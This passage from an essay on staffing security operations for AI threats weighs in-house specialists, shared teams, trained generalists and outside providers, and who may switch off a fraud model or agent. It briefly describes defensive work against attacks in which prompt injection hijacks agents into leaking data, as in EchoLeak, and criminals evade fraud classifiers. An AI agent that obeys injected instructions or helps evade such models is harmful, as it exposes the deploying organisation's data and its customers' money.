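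The supplier doesn't know what each customer's agent is supposed to do. It can make a model less likely to follow hidden instructions, but it can't tell that a purchasing agent has no reason to open bank details. Ten of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models and platforms. That is a reasonable expectation, but the customer still has to set the agent's permissions, keep its logs and limit its spending, most of which is familiar work for a security team.

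A company that builds its own models could ask its developers to defend them. But in Mink and colleagues' interviews, companies often hadn't made anyone clearly responsible for defending models, the security and machine-learning teams worked in isolation, and managers prioritised other goals. A specialist could connect the two teams, but naming a responsible person and arranging regular meetings would cost less and might solve much of the problem.

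The strongest objection to the third premise is that ordinary controls can prevent most of the damage without anyone recognising the attack. Collard (2026), who works for the security-training company KnowBe4, takes this view of prompt injection in *Beware the poisoned prompt*. She recommends isolating agents, giving them only the privileges they need and having conventional code control sensitive actions. She argues that these measures move the burden from people to the system.

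*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that even basic practices, such as rejecting invalid inputs and installing security updates, are difficult with modern machine learning. A chatbot, for instance, has to accept almost any sentence, so there is no simple definition of an invalid one. Other ordinary controls, such as least privilege, logging and isolation, avoid this problem because they work outside the model.

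Somebody still has to find every route data can leave by, including easily missed ones such as the display software in EchoLeak. A specialist could be most useful for this, in a few days' design review before the SOC has anything to monitor.

Isolation is much less useful against evasion. A fraud-detection model may have no internet access and no tools, but the bank still acts on its score. If a criminal gets a fraudulent payment classified as legitimate, the bank loses money even though the model never exceeded its privileges. The third premise is therefore weak for a company that uses hosted assistants with few permissions and much stronger for one that builds its own classifiers.

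### What the workforce surveys measure

Recent surveys show that security teams want more AI skills, but most don't show whether teams need specialists in attacks on AI. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in security operations and, separately, 69 executives. Of the practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work. Crowley warns that some analysts can't check the AI output they rely on. This is a good reason to train every analyst who uses an AI assistant, and having one specialist on the team can't replace that training.

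The certification body ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 security professionals online in May and June 2025. Its report, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, ranks AI first among the skills teams said they needed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) includes the views of company leaders as well as security experts. According to AB Magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, 804 people in 92 countries took part.

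| Survey | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SANS | 14% named a lack of skilled staff as their top challenge | Opinion about staffing in general |
| ISC2 | 41% said their teams needed AI skills | Perceived need, with no separate figure for defending AI systems |
| World Economic Forum | 87% thought AI-related vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk | Perceived change in risk |
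| World Economic Forum | 54% named a lack of knowledge or skills as a barrier to using AI for security | Difficulty in using AI, not in protecting it |
| World Economic Forum | 64% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier | Reported practice, but not its quality |

Some of these findings are weaker than they seem. A lack of skilled staff was the most common answer in the SANS survey, but 86% of practitioners gave a different one. The World Economic Forum's respondents were more concerned about generative AI leaking data (34%) than about attackers becoming more capable (29%). Such a leak doesn't require an attacker, since an employee can cause one by pasting a contract into a chatbot.

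Employers also seem less eager to hire for AI skills than security professionals expect. In ISC2's survey, 44% of professionals thought these skills were in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers prioritised them. Managers put cloud security first, at 29%. In the SANS survey, the technical skill SOCs most often wanted in recruits was SIEM experience. Crowley expects demand for generalist analysts with strong AI skills but finds no sign of it yet in hiring data.

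The surveys contain little evidence about performance. In ISC2's survey, 88% of respondents said a skills shortage had led to at least one significant security problem, such as an oversight or a misconfigured system. They judged the cause themselves, and most of the problems could happen in any IT department. Crowley reports that satisfaction with security technology scored 2.76 in more capable SOCs and 2.14 in less capable ones. He links the higher score to skilled staff in one place and to putting all of a SOC's data into the SIEM in another, so the scores don't show which of the two mattered.

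Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, whereas a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With six comparisons and only 12 people, the two results for security could easily be due to chance. In a separate study, students tried hacking challenges that included a poisoning attack and found them an engaging way to learn. Neither study shows that concern or training makes anyone better at handling an incident.

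None of these studies compares teams with and without a specialist. A large SOC could test the difference by giving several shifts the same simulated incidents and letting only some shifts call a specialist. It could compare how quickly each shift contained the attack, how many affected sessions it found and whether it identified the cause. Perceived need is weaker evidence than such a test, especially when SANS and ISC2 both sell training.

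### Four ways to arrange the expertise

A specialist inside the SOC gets to know its systems and logs, can write detection rules and can teach colleagues. But someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for only 24% of the week's 168 hours. Constant cover would need at least five people, even before allowing for holidays and illness. The other analysts therefore need to be able to contain an attack without the specialist's help.

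Such specialists are also hard to find and may be hard to keep. Only 18% of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey claimed knowledge of both general security and attacks on machine learning. SOC staff told Crowley that meaningful work was the most effective way to retain people, ahead of career progression, training and pay, so a specialist who waits months for a relevant incident may leave.

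**A shared AI security team on call** serves the SOC, the developers and any other department that runs models. Between incidents, it can test new systems. Crowley describes a similar arrangement for ordinary incidents, where staff from inside and outside the SOC take on response roles when needed. The team needs an on-call rota and access to the SOC's logs, or it will be as isolated as the teams that Mink and colleagues heard about.

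**Trained generalists with playbooks** are already on duty when an alert arrives. They cost the least, and their training is useful for other incidents too. In ISACA's *Cybersecurity staffing challenges persist with adaptability and soft skills in high demand*, 61% of more than 3,800 professionals rated adaptability a top qualification, and 60% chose hands-on experience. This suggests that employers value people who can learn new tasks, but it doesn't show that generalists can manage without specialists. Generalists are most likely to struggle with an attack the playbook doesn't cover.

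**An outside provider** can spread the cost of a specialist over many customers and sees more incidents than any one of them. Crowley found that SOCs most often outsource penetration testing, forensics, threat intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring, partly because they need some of these skills only occasionally. Adaptive testing is well suited to outsourcing for the same reason. But the provider won't know what each agent is supposed to do unless the customer explains it, and it may need access to prompts that contain confidential data. A customer without expertise may also struggle to judge the provider's work.

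A firm with 60 employees might rent an email assistant and a website chatbot but have no SOC, only an IT manager who also looks after laptops and passwords. Scoop's *New Report* cites a World Economic Forum finding that smaller organisations are twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience, so the firm may also lack basic security. A full-time AI specialist would be a poor use of its money. It would do better to train the IT manager, pay an outside provider for monitoring and give the assistant as few permissions as possible. A one-off specialist review might be worthwhile before the firm lets the assistant send email without approval.

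A bank that builds its own fraud models has a stronger case for specialist expertise. Criminals profit directly from evading the models, no supplier can retrain them for the bank, and isolating a model doesn't correct its wrong scores. The best choice is probably a shared team of the bank's data scientists, its fraud investigators and at least one security specialist. Trained SOC analysts would handle the first response at any hour, and an outside tester could check the team's defences once a year. A specialist inside the SOC makes sense if the bank runs enough models and agents for incidents to keep that person busy.

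### Who may switch off a model

An analyst who recognises an attack at 3 a.m. may not have the authority to stop it. The organisation has to decide in advance who does, because intervening unnecessarily and failing to intervene can both cause large losses. The table gives a workable division of authority for the two examples.

| Arrangement | Small firm: who may disconnect the assistant | Bank: who may take a fraud model out of use |
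|---|---|---|
| Specialist inside the SOC | The specialist, if the firm had one, or the IT manager | The head of fraud, on the specialist's advice |
| Shared team on call | The IT manager, since the firm is too small for such a team | The team's duty lead, under limits agreed with the head of fraud |
| Trained generalists | The IT manager or a named deputy | The SOC's shift leader, but only to switch to an approved backup |
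| Outside provider | The provider, if the contract allows it, or the IT manager | The bank's duty manager, after a call from the provider |

The small firm can't switch off the supplier's model, but it can disconnect the assistant from its mailboxes and cancel its access keys. This does little harm, because employees can read their own email for a day. The firm should therefore let the provider disconnect the assistant on reasonable suspicion and investigate afterwards. The provider needs an account with permission to do this and a contract clause that allows it.

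A bank has to be more careful with a fraud model, because switching it off could help the criminals. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 fraudulent payments a day. The model stops 800, and a backup system of fixed rules would stop 500. Attackers then discover a trick that gets another 100 payments a day past the model, so it now stops 700. If the bank switched to the backup, 200 more fraudulent payments would get through each day. On these figures, it should keep the model running, add a rule against the trick and switch only if the model stops fewer than 500 payments a day. In practice, the bank would also consider the size of the payments and the number of honest customers each system blocks.

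The bank can set a lower threshold for suspending its AI agents. If an injection hijacks a customer-service agent, the SOC's shift leader should be able to suspend it immediately, since employees can answer customers while the team investigates. For a fraud model, the shift leader should first call the person responsible, but may switch to the approved backup if nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes and the losses have passed an agreed limit.

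The rules for restarting an agent should be stricter than those for stopping it, because the pressure to restore the service may be strong. The shift leader can suspend an agent without anyone else's approval, but both its owner and the security team should agree before it gets its tools back. The bank should also practise the switch to the backup, ideally at a quiet hour, to find out whether the people with authority also have the passwords and whether the backup can handle a normal day's payments.
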